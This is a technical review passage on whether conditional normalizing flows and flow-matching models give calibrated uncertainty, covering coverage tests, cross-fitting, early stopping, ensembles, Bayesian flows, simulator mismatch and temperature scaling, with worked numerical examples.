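Medlej, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Turbulence Prediction for Seeing Using Machine Learning*, used an autoregressive flow to forecast "seeing", the blurring of star images by atmospheric turbulence. The flow uses two hours of measurements from Maunakea in Hawaii to predict the next two hours in 12 ten-minute steps. In an example that used only the first two of these steps, regions meant to contain 20% of outcomes contained 32%, while regions meant to contain 80% contained only 68%.

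The flow was therefore underconfident near the center of its predictions and overconfident further out. The radar flow had a milder version of the same problem in the hardest new environment, where its 50% intervals covered 53% of outcomes and its 95% intervals covered 90%. In both cases, more outcomes than predicted fell near the center and more fell far from it, so neither flow was simply too narrow or too wide.

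Coverage on new nights could be worse than in this example. Medlej and colleagues cut the measurements into 71,906 overlapping windows and randomly split them into training, validation and test sets. Each window starts ten minutes after the previous one, so neighboring windows share 23 of their 24 measurements. About 97% of the test windows would have had a direct neighbor in the training data. Most of the outcomes the flow had to predict were therefore already in its training data, so the test shows little about how it would perform on new nights.

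### Which differences the evidence can explain

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Numbers in x | Data | What the measure checks | Where the test cases come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermans and colleagues | Up to 3 | 1,024–131,072 simulations | Highest-density regions | New runs of the same simulator |
| Dheur and Ben Taieb, tables | 2–16 | 103–50,000 rows | Lengths of latent codes | Random rows of the same table |
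| Dheur and Ben Taieb, images | 196,608 | 14,630 training images | Lengths of latent codes | Separate images of the same kind |
| Sosa Marco and colleagues | 1 | 506–63,600 rows | Prediction intervals | Held-out rows of the same table |
| Mueller and colleagues | 51 or 78 | More than 320,000 frames in the largest dataset | Intervals for each coordinate | Random splits, new people or new environments |
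| Medlej and colleagues | 12 | 71,906 windows | Highest-density regions | Windows that overlap with the training data |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of dataset size, because Hermans and colleagues varied the number of simulations while keeping the problem the same. Overconfidence tended to be worse with fewer simulations. The results for the tabular datasets suggest the same, even after allowing for chance error in small test sets. But neither study found an amount of data that guarantees good calibration.

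The effect of dimension is much less clear. The radar flow predicts 51 or 78 numbers and has nearly correct intervals, while some flows that predict 16 numbers have large errors. The radar flow's density isn't necessarily more accurate, because the flows were tested differently. The radar flow was tested one coordinate at a time, so a small error in every coordinate stays small. The latent-code test combines the coordinates, so small errors in the same direction add up.

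The comparison of environments is more informative because the type of model, the measure and the outcome stayed the same. The flow's 95% intervals covered 90% to 95% of the true values, depending on which environment was new, so the choice of environment alone could roughly double the miss rate. Four environments are too few to tell how low coverage could fall in a fifth.

None of these studies reports separate results for regions that should contain 99.9% of outcomes. The simulator tests used at least 5,000 cases, and the largest tabular test sets had about 7,500, which is too few to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The radar test sets contain more frames, but these are successive moments from a few people, so they provide much less independent evidence about rare errors than their number suggests.

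## Why does the predicted spread come out too narrow or too wide?

To be calibrated, a flow's predicted spread has to account for both the real scatter of outcomes and the flow's own error about their center. The flow can learn the size of that error only if the error appears on the training pairs. A flow that has partly memorized the pairs makes smaller errors on them than on new inputs, so its predictions for new inputs are too narrow. A flow that has not yet learned how outcomes depend on c makes large errors on the training pairs, so its predictions are wide. Two studies from October 2026 examined these cases, one for likelihood training and one for flow matching.

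### Errors that shrink on the training pairs

Suppose two cars approach the junction with the same input, and the true standard deviation of their position is 2 meters, which is a variance of 4 square meters. If a network places the predicted center at the average of the two recorded positions, the expected squared distance from that center to each car is 2. For a third car with the same input, the expected squared distance is 6, of which 4 comes from the car's own scatter and 2 from the error in averaging only two cars. A model that learns its spread from the first two cars will therefore predict a third of the variance required for the third.

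Regier proves a general version of this. Let m be the center that a trained model predicts for one of its training inputs, x the recorded outcome there, and x′ a fresh outcome for the same input. For each coordinate,

E(x′ − m)² − E(x − m)² = 2 Cov(x, m)

The covariance measures how strongly the predicted center follows the chance part of the recorded outcome. In the two-car example it is 2, which gives the difference of 4. It tends to grow during training, and it is zero if the model never trained on that pair.

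A network that predicts only the center also has smaller errors on training data than on test data, but this usually does little harm. Likelihood training also fits the spread to these smaller training errors, so the predicted spread is too narrow for test data.

For example, suppose the true standard deviation is 1, but outcomes in the training set scatter around the predicted centers with a standard deviation of only 0.8. The model learns 0.8, so its 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.8 = 1.57 to either side of the center. Suppose also that the predicted centers miss the true ones with a variance of 0.2. New outcomes then scatter around the predicted centers with a variance of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, or a standard deviation of 1.095. The interval extends only 1.43 of these standard deviations to either side, so it contains about 85% of new outcomes and misses about 15%, three times the intended 5%.

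The interval contains too few outcomes mainly because the learned spread is too narrow. With perfect centers, the same interval would still contain only 88% of outcomes, whereas keeping the imperfect centers and predicting a standard deviation of 1, the true scatter, would raise coverage to 93%. The correct standard deviation to predict here is 1.095, slightly more than the true scatter, because it must also account for the error in the predicted centers.

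None of this shows up on the training pairs, where the predicted spread matches the errors. Regier proves that if a Gaussian model can freely rescale its variances, its reduced chi-square on the training pairs is exactly 1 when the training likelihood is at its maximum.

### What early stopping trades off

Early stopping limits the shrinkage, but it stops training the center and the spread at the same time. Regier followed a training run on a problem with a known answer, in which x has 200 coordinates and c is a noisy copy of x. With 10,000 training pairs, the predicted centers kept improving on held-out data for 337 passes through the training data, while the calibration of the spread got steadily worse. The validation likelihood was best at pass 278, when the centers could still improve but the calibration had already worsened. A similar network trained only to predict the center reached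 a lower error than this run ever did.

Without early stopping, the predicted spread can come out too narrow. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, flows trained for a fixed time with no other safeguards were overconfident on two of four benchmark simulators. The problem was worst with few simulations but persisted with more. On the other two simulators, average coverage was closer to correct, although it sometimes varied a lot between training runs.

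The same paper includes a cosmology problem with 900 training simulations, where the flow infers the density of matter and the size of its fluctuations from 39 summary numbers. The standard flow was severely overconfident, even though x has only these two coordinates. The test set had 100 cases, so the exact coverage is uncertain.

### Learning the spread from held-out errors

Regier's remedy, called cross-fitting, takes the center and the spread from different data:

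1. Split the training pairs at random into ten equal groups, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a network on the other nine to predict the average outcome by minimizing squared error.
3. For each pair, subtract the prediction of the network that did not train on that pair. What remains is called the residual.
4. Train a conditional flow on all the residuals, with c and the predicted center as its inputs.

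For a new input, one of the ten networks predicts the center and the flow models the distribution around it. In the numerical example above, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 1.095, and a flow that learned this spread would have the right coverage.

The flow in step 4 can still overfit. But the residuals are centered near zero, as a newly initialized flow usually is, so training can stop as soon as the flow's spread and shape are right. For flows, this argument is an intuition supported by experiments, because the calibration proof covers only Gaussian models.

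Regier compared standard and cross-fitted spline flows on three synthetic problems and one from astronomy, each with 10,000 training pairs. In the astronomy problem, a massive object's gravity has distorted the image of a distant galaxy, and the flow infers the undistorted galaxy as a 16 by 16 pixel grid. The log-likelihoods for this problem are medians over ten training runs, and the other figures are averages.

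| Problem | Numbers in x | Reduced chi-square, standard | Reduced chi-square, cross-fitted | Test log-likelihood, standard | Test log-likelihood, cross-fitted | Log-likelihood of the exact density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 200 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −169.7 | −133.9 | −122.8 |
| Funnel, where the spread varies enormously | 200 | 0.995 | 1.07 | −59.0 | 38.1 | 178.7 |
| Two-part mixture | 20 | 0.815 | 1.00 | −3.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
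| Gravitational lensing | 256 | 1.196 | 1.025 | 2.6 | 60.1 | Unknown |

In the lensing problem, a reduced chi-square of 1.196 means the predicted standard deviations were typically about 9% too small. If the errors were Gaussian, 95% intervals would contain about 93% of outcomes, so the overconfidence was mild. Correcting a 9% error in the spread of a Gaussian would add only about 2 to the log-likelihood. The actual improvement was much larger, raising the density at the true galaxy by about 25% per pixel, so most of it must have come from better centers, whose mean squared error fell from 0.124 to 0.050.

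Regier tested such a correction on a Gaussian model for the Gaussian problem. Multiplying all the model's standard deviations by one fitted number lowered the reduced chi-square from 1.095 to 1.002 but raised the log-likelihood by only 0.4. A cross-fitted version of the model, which averaged three center networks per fold, had a log-likelihood 12.9 higher than the uncorrected model's.

In the synthetic tests, likelihood training did not always make the flows' predicted spread too narrow. Judged by reduced chi-square, the standard flows were close to 1 on two problems and underconfident on the third. The clearest overconfidence, a reduced chi-square of 1.51, came from a Gaussian model on the funnel problem. Early stopping probably explains part of the difference. On the Gaussian problem, the standard flow's centers had a mean squared error of 0.306, compared with a best possible value of 0.2.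 Its spread was about wide enough to cover that extra error, so cross-fitting helped mainly by making the centers more accurate and the density sharper.

This flow was poorly calibrated even though its reduced chi-square was 0.98. In a TARP test, its coverage curve was up to 0.415 away from the diagonal, compared with 0.022 for the cross-fitted flow.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a variant in which Regier changed only the source of the residuals, taking them from networks that had already trained on the same pairs. The centers were just as accurate, but the reduced chi-square rose from 1.00 to 1.16. Two alternative losses, designed to keep the predicted variance from interfering with the fit of the center, left a Gaussian model almost as overconfident as before.

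Cross-fitting matters most when x has many coordinates and data are scarce. With two coordinates, it made almost no difference on any of the synthetic problems. In another test with Gaussian models and 200 coordinates, it raised the log-likelihood by 64 with 1,000 training pairs but by only 1 with 100,000. Online training, which simulates new pairs for every step, avoids the problem. Its main drawback is the extra computation. Training for the lensing problem took an hour instead of seven and a half minutes.

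Averaging several flows, which Hermans and colleagues found raises coverage, made the predicted spread too wide in these experiments. Mixtures of ten standard flows had reduced chi-squares of 0.68, 0.23 and 0.72 on the synthetic problems and 0.875 on lensing. A value of 0.23 means that the predicted standard deviations were about twice as large as they should have been. Averaging made the centers more accurate without making the predictions narrower. The mixtures still had higher log-likelihoods than single flows.

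In *Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows*, Eckner, Calore and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to gamma-ray telescopes. A conditional flow models the positions and energies of unwanted cosmic-ray events, and a separate network predicts how many there will be. To estimate how much single observing runs depart from these predictions, they compared each run with models trained without it. The number of events varied by about 15% between runs, and they built this variation into the simulator used to train their final flow.

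That final flow also shows that a flow can predict the right spread around the wrong center. On 1,000 simulations of the Crab Nebula that were not used for training or for choosing when to stop training, it predicted the correct width for the source's brightness, but the true brightness was on average 0.16 predicted standard deviations below the predicted median. The offset came from simulated sources with unusually steep or flat energy spectra and was negligible for spectra like the Crab's.

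### Changing the loss instead

Two other approaches keep a single flow and add a penalty to its training loss. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* penalizes log-densities that change steeply when c or x moves slightly:

loss = average negative log-likelihood + ε × (average squared gradient of the log-density)^½

A narrow spike around a training pair has steep sides, so the penalty discourages it. The formula approximates the worst average loss over all data distributions within a distance ε of the training set. On the cosmology problem, flows trained this way had the most accurate coverage and the best likelihood of the four methods compared. If ε is too large, the predictions become needlessly wide. Searching for a good ε is also slow. In one test, a single training run took 93 seconds and the full search took 1,521 seconds.

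*Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for wrong coverage to the training loss. It runs the highest-density coverage test on each training batch, sorts the resulting fractions and penalizes their squared distance from evenly spaced values. The loss still includes the likelihood because a model that ignores c can also have perfect coverage.

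Flows trained with this penalty matched or outperformed earlier methods in coverage and likelihood on six benchmark problems. But the penalty is computed on the training pairs, so it cannot measure errors that appear only on new data. In the numerical example above, coverage on the training pairs is already correct, so the penalty would have no effect. This may be why flows trained with it were still overconfident on the cosmology problem, although less so than standard flows.

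### Mixing the outcomes of neighboring inputs

In flow matching, by contrast, a network that has not finished learning tends to predict too wide a spread. Neural networks usually learn broad trends before fine detail, so early in training the predicted velocity changes too little from one input to the next. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this smoothing makes the predicted distributions too wide on average.

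Suppose the outcome alternates between −1 and +1 from one input to the next, without any noise. A squared-error network that is too smooth to follow the alternation predicts 0 everywhere, with no indication of the error. A flow-matching model with the same limitation treats neighboring inputs as one input with two possible outcomes. Half of its samples are −1 and half are +1, so its prediction has mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance is 0, so the excess variance is 1. This equals the squared bias, since the predicted mean is off by 1 at every input.

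The samples reach −1 and +1 instead of gathering at 0 because the smoothed velocity is a weighted average over neighboring inputs. At each point along the path from noise to outcome, an input's weight is proportional to how likely its samples are to be there. Late on the path, a sample at 0.8 almost certainly came from an input whose outcome is +1, so the velocity carries it to +1. Averaging over neighboring inputs without these weights would still smooth the mean, but the extra variance would not appear in the same way.

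Sharma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

E[learned variance at c] ≥ E[true variance at c] + E[(learned mean at c − true mean at c)²]

where each average is over inputs. When x has several coordinates, the same inequality holds for any weighted sum of them.

The proof starts by showing that the learned density at c is a mixture of the true densities at nearby inputs. The variance of a mixture has two parts: the average variance of its components and the variance of their means. Over all inputs, the first part averages to the true variance. The second part exceeds the squared bias by an average of

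2 E[ Sf(c) × (f(c) − Sf(c)) ]

where f(c) is the true mean and Sf(c) its smoothed version. This is never negative, because the smoothing shrinks each pattern in f by a factor between 0 and 1.

In the alternating example, Sf is 0 everywhere, so the two sides are equal, but with milder smoothing they differ. Suppose the model puts 75% of its samples at the right outcome and 25% at the wrong one. Its mean is then off by 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.25, but the variance is 0.75. The model is underconfident because it gives only 75% probability to something that always happens.

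The theorem applies to idealized training with unlimited data, where a penalty smooths the velocity over c but not over time or position. It assumes that the weights on neighboring inputs are never negative and have essentially the same shape at every time and position. The smoothing must also be symmetric between inputs and never reverse a pattern in f. The noise must have the same distribution for every input, variances must be finite, and the velocity must determine a unique flow.

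The assumption about the shape of the weights is least plausible near the end of the path when outcomes have little noise. Sharma and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting weights of the assumed shape to trained networks on a one-dimensional problem. The fit was good over much of the path and worse near the end, but the final distributions looked very similar.

Experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. Sharma and colleagues smoothed the velocity in three ways: by stopping a neural network's training early, by penalizing rapid changes over c, and by using a classical smoothing method instead of a neural network. Across four target functions and different amounts of smoothing, the correlation between squared bias and excess variance was 0.85. The excess variance was usually close to or above the squared bias.

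One study compared flow matching with a Gaussian network, dropout, an ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, at training stages chosen so that all five had a similar bias. The other methods concentrated their probability around the smoothed mean, while the flow placed much of it near the values the outcome actually takes. Only the flow's coverage stayed close to the stated level.

All four alternatives build their predictions from Gaussians around a predicted mean, so the comparison does not show that the effect is specific to flow matching. A likelihood-trained flow also mixes the outcomes of two inputs when its conditioning network cannot distinguish them, as happens at the junction if the network discards the turn signal.

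In either kind of flow, part of the sample variance can therefore be epistemic, and the predicted density does not separate that part from real randomness. Anyone who treats all the variance in an undertrained flow's samples as aleatoric will overestimate how random the outcomes are.

### Coverage before and after overfitting

Sharma and colleagues tested coverage at the 75%, 90% and 95% levels in three areas:

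- **Evaluating robot behavior.** In three simulated environments, the flow predicted the total reward a robot would collect after a given action. Each dataset had 200,000 examples, and x was a single number.
- **Predicting how cells respond.** On three datasets, the flow predicted gene activity, summarized by 50 or 100 numbers, after researchers had activated genes or added drugs or signaling proteins.
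- **Imitating demonstrations.** The flow predicted the next eight movements of a device pushing a T-shaped block, which makes 16 numbers.

In all three areas, coverage on held-out data was close to or above the stated level until overfitting began, then fell. Coverage on the training data stayed at or above the stated level throughout. In the robot-reward tests, the predicted variance tended to be larger where the flow's mean was less accurate.

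The researchers treated the unreliable period as starting once validation loss had gone a tenth of the planned training time without improving by a minimum percentage. This rule does not require measuring coverage, but the minimum ranged from 0.01% for cells to 5% for the block-pushing task, so someone has to choose it for each kind of problem.

The cell results provide little evidence about new treatments. The held-out cells were chosen at random and had received the same treatments as the training cells, so the flow had already been trained on many examples for each c.

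### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies use different losses, but overfitting leads to the same result under both. If every training input occurs only once, the velocity that minimizes the flow-matching loss on the training data carries all the noise for an input to its one recorded outcome. The predicted spread then vanishes at that input, just as it does when likelihood training produces a spike. Regier's argument also predicts the pattern that Sharma and colleagues observed, in which coverage dropped on held-out data but remained high on training data.

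Conversely, Regier's standard flow on the Gaussian problem had inaccurate centers and a spread that roughly covered their errors, much like an undertrained flow-matching model. The stage of training therefore seems to matter more than the loss. The spread can include errors in the center only until the model fits the training pairs so closely that those errors no longer appear on them.

The number of coordinates and examples affects how clearly these stages separate. In Regier's 200-coordinate run, the spread was already getting worse while the centers were still improving, so no stopping point was good for both. With one coordinate and 200,000 examples, Sharma and colleagues found that coverage stayed approximately right for a long period. Stopping before overfitting is probably a safer way to get a usable spread in problems like theirs than in high-dimensional problems with little data.

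Neither study trained both kinds of flow on the same data and followed their coverage over time, so the effect of the loss remains uncertain. A useful check on a particular model is to compare the squared errors of its predicted centers on training and held-out pairs. In the numerical example above, these are 0.64 and 1.2, and the gap suggests that the spread is too narrow. If the two errors are nearly equal but both large, the spread probably includes errors that a better model could remove.

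## Does the uncertainty grow when the input is unfamiliar?

Held-out pairs can show whether the predicted spread is right, but only for inputs that resemble the training data. Nothing in training makes a conditional flow less certain on other inputs, because the loss averages only over inputs in the training data.

On unfamiliar inputs, the flow's prediction depends on how the conditioning network extrapolates. Suppose the network reads only a car's speed and has trained on speeds from 5 to 15 meters per second, where the correct spread falls steadily from 4 meters to 2. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output eventually follows a straight line outside the training data. If ln σ keeps falling at the same rate, the spread halves with every further 10 meters per second, and at 35 meters per second the flow predicts a spread of 50 centimeters. If the spread had been rising with speed,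 it would keep growing, or level off if the flow capped its log-scale. The predicted center is also extrapolated, so the flow can predict a narrow peak in the wrong place. The radar flow of Mueller and colleagues widened its predictions in the hardest new environment, but by much less than its errors grew.

### Three ways an input can mislead

An input may be rare, like a car approaching on ice. The true p(x|c) is fixed, but the flow has few examples to learn it from, so more data would help.

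The relation between c and x may also change. Suppose the city closes the road to the right of the T-junction. The cars approach as before, so nothing about c is unusual, but now they all turn left. The flow still predicts 70% left and 30% right. Only new outcomes can reveal the change, and they do so quickly, since ten left turns in a row would have a probability of only 3% under the flow's prediction.

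In neural posterior estimation, a mismatch between the simulator and the real world does not always make real observations look unfamiliar. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the simulator adds a fixed offset to every reading and the real instrument does not. The flow then infers a parameter that is too low by the size of the offset. The readings still look normal, because the simulator could have produced them from that lower value.

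Collecting more readings makes this worse. Suppose the offset is 0.5, individual readings have a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is broad. With four readings, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. With 100 readings, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the interval almost never contains the true value.

### What a wrong simulator does to the posterior

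In the offset example, the flow returns the correct posterior for an incorrect simulator. Kühmichel and colleagues also warn of a second error, in which the network does not return even that posterior. This error can arise when real observations look unlike any simulated ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that computes a separate posterior for each observation, avoids it once it has converged.

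Their software checks for such cases by comparing the conditioning network's features for a real observation with those for simulated ones. This can detect an unusual observation but would not detect the offset.

Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of a wrong simulator on a problem with a known answer. The unknown x is the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, and c consists of points drawn from that Gaussian. They made either the prior or the model of the observations wrong by adjustable amounts and used 100 simulations. They tested how easily a classifier could distinguish the flow's samples from samples of the correct model's posterior.

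The flow's accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, and a wrong prior reduced it more than a wrong model of the observations. Even a perfect network would lose some accuracy. Suppose c is a single observed point whose noise has a variance of 1 in each coordinate. If the true prior is centered at 0 with the same variance, the posterior has mean c/2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If the simulations use a prior centered at 4, the exact posterior mean becomes (c + 4)/2, which is almost three standard deviations too high. The benchmark compares the samples only with the correct model's posterior, so it can't separate this error from the network's own.

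Vetter and colleagues also tested TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, in place of the flow. It takes the simulated pairs as part of its input and predicts x one coordinate at a time, without further training. It also became less accurate, but it did better than the flow over a wider range of mismatches. This advantage may not be specific to wrong simulators, because with 100 simulations TabPFN was also more accurate on most benchmark problems where the simulator was right.

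### Correcting the posterior with a few real cases

Researchers sometimes have a small number of real observations for which they know the true parameters. Ruhlmann and colleagues use these labelled cases to correct a flow trained on simulations:

1. Train a conditional flow on simulated pairs as usual.
2. For each labelled case, run the simulator with the true parameters. Train a flow-matching model to turn the real observation into a simulated one of this kind.
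3. Give the translated observation to the flow from step 1, which now receives an input similar to its training data, and draw samples of x.
4. Train a second flow-matching model that starts from these samples instead of Gaussian noise and carries them to the true parameters.

The two flow-matching models train together. The second model has less to learn than one that starts from noise, because the samples in step 4 should already be roughly right.

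Ruhlmann and colleagues tested the method with 50,000 simulations and 10 to 1,000 labelled cases. Two of their four problems used real equipment, including one that used the air pressure inside a wind tunnel to infer how far a hatch was open. The method was generally more accurate than the three alternatives, especially with few labelled cases, and its calibration improved as the number of labelled cases grew. But on one synthetic problem with few labelled cases, one of the alternatives, which made much flatter predictions, was better calibrated.

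Another competing method, which trained a flow on simulations and then fine-tuned it on the labelled cases, often gave narrow posteriors that missed the true value. In one problem, the simulator modelled a pendulum without friction. With 10 or 50 labelled cases, the fine-tuned flow estimated the swing's frequency accurately but got the amplitude, which friction affects most, wrong. Ruhlmann and colleagues suspect that the conditioning network produces misleading features for real observations because it learned from simulated ones.

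Their own correction also depends on the labelled cases coming from the conditions in which people will use the model. Ten cases are far too few to check the result's coverage.

### Ensembles of flows

One can also try to measure epistemic uncertainty directly, from the disagreement between flows trained with different random starting points or on different resamples of the data. The variance of their averaged density is the sum of the average variance of the flows, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five flows each predict a standard deviation of 2 meters for an unfamiliar car, with means 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26 meters to the left. The aleatoric variance is 4 square meters and the epistemic variance is 18, so the total standard deviation is about 4.7 meters.

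This split misses disagreement about shape. If one flow predicts that the car will stop in the middle and another predicts an equal chance of each turn, both have a mean of 0 and the epistemic part is zero. Entropy gives a better measure for flows:

epistemic part = entropy of the averaged density − average entropy of the individual densities

This measure is zero only if all the flows predict the same density. For the two flows that disagree about stopping, it equals ln 2 (about 0.69), the largest possible value for two equally weighted models. Because each flow can evaluate its density at any point, samples from the flows are enough to estimate it.

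Physicists already include disagreement between flows in their error estimates. *Search for new scalars via X → SH → bb̄bb̄* (2026) reports a search for new particles with the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider, where a flow helps predict what known processes would produce. The physicists trained the flow repeatedly, each time pairing it with a different sample from another uncertain part of the prediction. The variation between the trained flows was a larger source of uncertainty than that other part.

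### Bayesian flows

A Bayesian flow is built from Bayesian neural networks, so every draw of the weights gives a different density. The draws act like the members of an ensemble, so the uncertainty can be split in the same way. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for moving the weight distributions away from a prior. The penalty is divided by the number of training examples, so it has less effect as the dataset grows.

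*Know What You Don't Flow* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the variation between draws behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, using a two-dimensional density with a known formula and training sets of 125 to 512,000 points. The typical variation shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training points, so 16 times as much data cut it to a quarter. This is the expected rate, but matching it does not prove that the variation has the right size.

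When Butter and colleagues added random errors of up to 10% to the density values used for training, the Bayesian flow's estimated uncertainty did not grow to match. A second model did track these errors. It combines an ordinary flow with a small network that predicts how far the flow's density is from the training target. This requires a target density, which is normally unknown, so Butter and colleagues approximated one. They trained a classifier to distinguish real data from samples of a rough model, then used its output to correct that model's density.

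A repeat of the data-size test used simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, with 16 numbers per event. With few training events, a network of 6.4 million parameters gave a larger uncertainty than one of 1.3 million. The proposed explanation is that the data hardly constrain some of the weights, which drift back to the prior. With around 100,000 events, their uncertainties agreed. The reported uncertainty therefore depends partly on the size of the network and is least reliable when data are scarce.

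### HybridFlow

Van Katwyk and Bergen's separate predictor is a second network, trained after the flow to predict the outcome from c and the flow's latent code. In most of their tests, it used dropout, which switches off a random 20% of its units on each run. They use the variance of its predictions over 30 or 50 runs as the epistemic uncertainty, and add the variance of the flow's samples to get the total.

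This was tested on estimating the distance to each point in photographs of rooms, with 795 training images. The maps of epistemic uncertainty were brighter on objects and textures that were rare in the training data, as one would hope, but this was judged by eye, not measured.

The total uncertainty would probably hardly change. The prediction intervals had an average width of 4.76. The flow alone contributed a width of 4.70 and the second network an epistemic width of 0.64 (widths combine like standard deviations, so they do not add up). If an unfamiliar object tripled the epistemic width, the total would grow by only about 7%. The intervals contained 99% of the true distances, but they were about 20 times as wide as the typical error of 0.24.

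In a second application, Van Katwyk and Bergen used an ensemble instead of dropout to reproduce the results of ice-sheet simulations. The intervals contained 95% of the values for Antarctica and 96% for Greenland, compared with 90% and 91% for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method.

HybridFlow does not estimate the epistemic uncertainty of the flow itself. Van Katwyk and Bergen acknowledge this and expect that uncertainty to be small, but it could be large on an unfamiliar input. If the flow extrapolates to a spread of 50 centimeters on such an input, the aleatoric part of the estimate is wrong, and disagreement in the second network may not compensate for the error.

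### A test of 128 flows

Disagreement between ensemble members can understate the error even on familiar data. In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) asked whether an ensemble's uncertainty is large enough to cover the difference between its density and the true one. The flows had no input c, so every test point came from the same distribution as the training data.

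No fitted density is exact. Even when a model's family contains the true density, fitting its P parameters to N points leaves an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of about P/(2N). A powerful enough test can detect this error with roughly N/P new points, so a test that treats the fit as exact will eventually reject even a good model. Badaracco and colleagues instead tested whether the data were compatible with the model within its stated uncertainty.

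Each ensemble contained up to 128 flows, picked at random from 512 trained for the same problem, each on a different resample of 100,000 points. The ensemble's density is a weighted sum of its members' densities, with weights fitted to the training data. The statistical uncertainty of those weights is the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. The test first adjusts the weights within this uncertainty to fit new data as well as possible, then checks whether adding 500 adjustable local corrections improves the fit by more than chance would. A model that passes should have a median p-value of 0.5. The lowest p-value the test could return was about 0.01.

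| Problem | Flows | New points | Median p-value, density treated as exact | Median p-value, weight uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 32 | 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Two dimensions | 128 | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Two dimensions | 128 | 200,000 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Four dimensions | 128 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In two dimensions, the 128 flows passed the test even when there were twice as many new points as training points. The four-dimensional problem described jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, using four numbers for each jet. On this problem, the ensemble failed when there were a fifth as many new points as training points, whether or not the test included the uncertainty.

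The flows in the ensemble had made similar mistakes. However many were combined, their density visibly differed from the data around sharp peaks, yet the uncertainty in the fitted weights was negligible. Suppose a peak has a true height of 1 and every flow puts it between 0.78 and 0.82. Any average with non-negative weights is then also close to 0.8, and the small differences between the flows suggest an error of about 0.02 instead of 0.2. The fitted weights could be negative, which lets the ensemble go beyond the range of its members, but only by exaggerating differences that already exist among them.

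The result applies to this way of measuring the uncertainty, which varies the weights but not the flows. Badaracco and colleagues say retraining the whole ensemble for every simulated dataset in the test might work better, but would take too much computation. For a mixture of Gaussians, they could calculate the uncertainty of all the parameters. Including this uncertainty let them trust the same model on up to ten times as many new points.

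### Errors that all the models share

If two flows predict different densities for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be wrong in the same way. Suppose each flow's predicted center is

μ_k = true center + b + e_k

where b is an error common to all the flows and the e_k are independent errors with mean 0 and variance v. The differences between flows do not contain b, so their disagreement only measures v. Averaging K flows gives an expected squared error of b² + v/K. With b = 3 meters and v = 0.25 square meters, this is 9.05 for five flows and 9.002 for 128. Adding flows barely reduces the error, and the disagreement still suggests an error of half a meter or less.

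Disagreement is therefore most useful for rare inputs, where the flows have few training examples in common and may extrapolate differently. It doesn't reveal errors that all the flows share. After the road closure, every flow trained on the old data would still predict 30% right turns. With the offset simulator, every flow would infer the same wrong value. The flows would also share an error if they all used one frozen encoder that discards the turn signal.

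Some shared assumptions can be varied. Kühmichel and colleagues describe adding a doubtful assumption, such as the width of the prior, to the input c and training one flow on simulations with many values of it. A user can then change the value and see how much the prediction changes. Butter and colleagues did this with the mass of the top quark, training on 13 values from 167 to 179 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics). When they drew the mass from a Gaussian centered at 173 GeV, the flow's distribution of reconstructed masses matched that of the full simulation. The method covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary, and only over the range of values in the training data.

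## Can miscalibration be corrected after training?

Recalibrating on held-out data can correct a trained flow's average coverage almost exactly without changing its weights. It can't guarantee the right coverage for each input, because real data rarely contain two cases with the same input. If scientists have a formula for p(c|x), the probability of the input given the outcome, they can correct each prediction separately by reweighting the flow's samples.

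### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling raises the predicted density to the power 1/T and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the variance by T, so a T of 4 doubles the standard deviation and a T below 1 reduces it. The same T applies to every input, so only one number needs to be fit to held-out data.

A single T would not have fixed the forecasts of atmospheric blurring described earlier, because the predictions had to become narrower near the center and wider further out. Their 20% regions contained 32% of outcomes, and their 80% regions contained 68%. Medlej and colleagues therefore let T vary with the stated probability of the region, along a curve with five fitted coefficients. To sample from the corrected density, they resampled the flow's samples with weights equal to the ratio of the corrected density to the original. They judged the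 flow's corrected coverage adequate, but a Gaussian process remained clearly miscalibrated after the same treatment, even with a more flexible curve for T.

Resampling can only reuse outcomes the flow has already produced. For a Gaussian prediction, the resampling weights have infinite variance once the temperature T reaches 2, so a few samples from the tails can dominate the result.

Temperature scaling can also fix one error while introducing another. Suppose a flow predicts the correct 70–30 split at the junction, but its peaks are half as wide as they should be. Setting T to 4 corrects the width but changes the split to about 55–45, because raising a density to a power below 1 brings the peaks closer to equal height.

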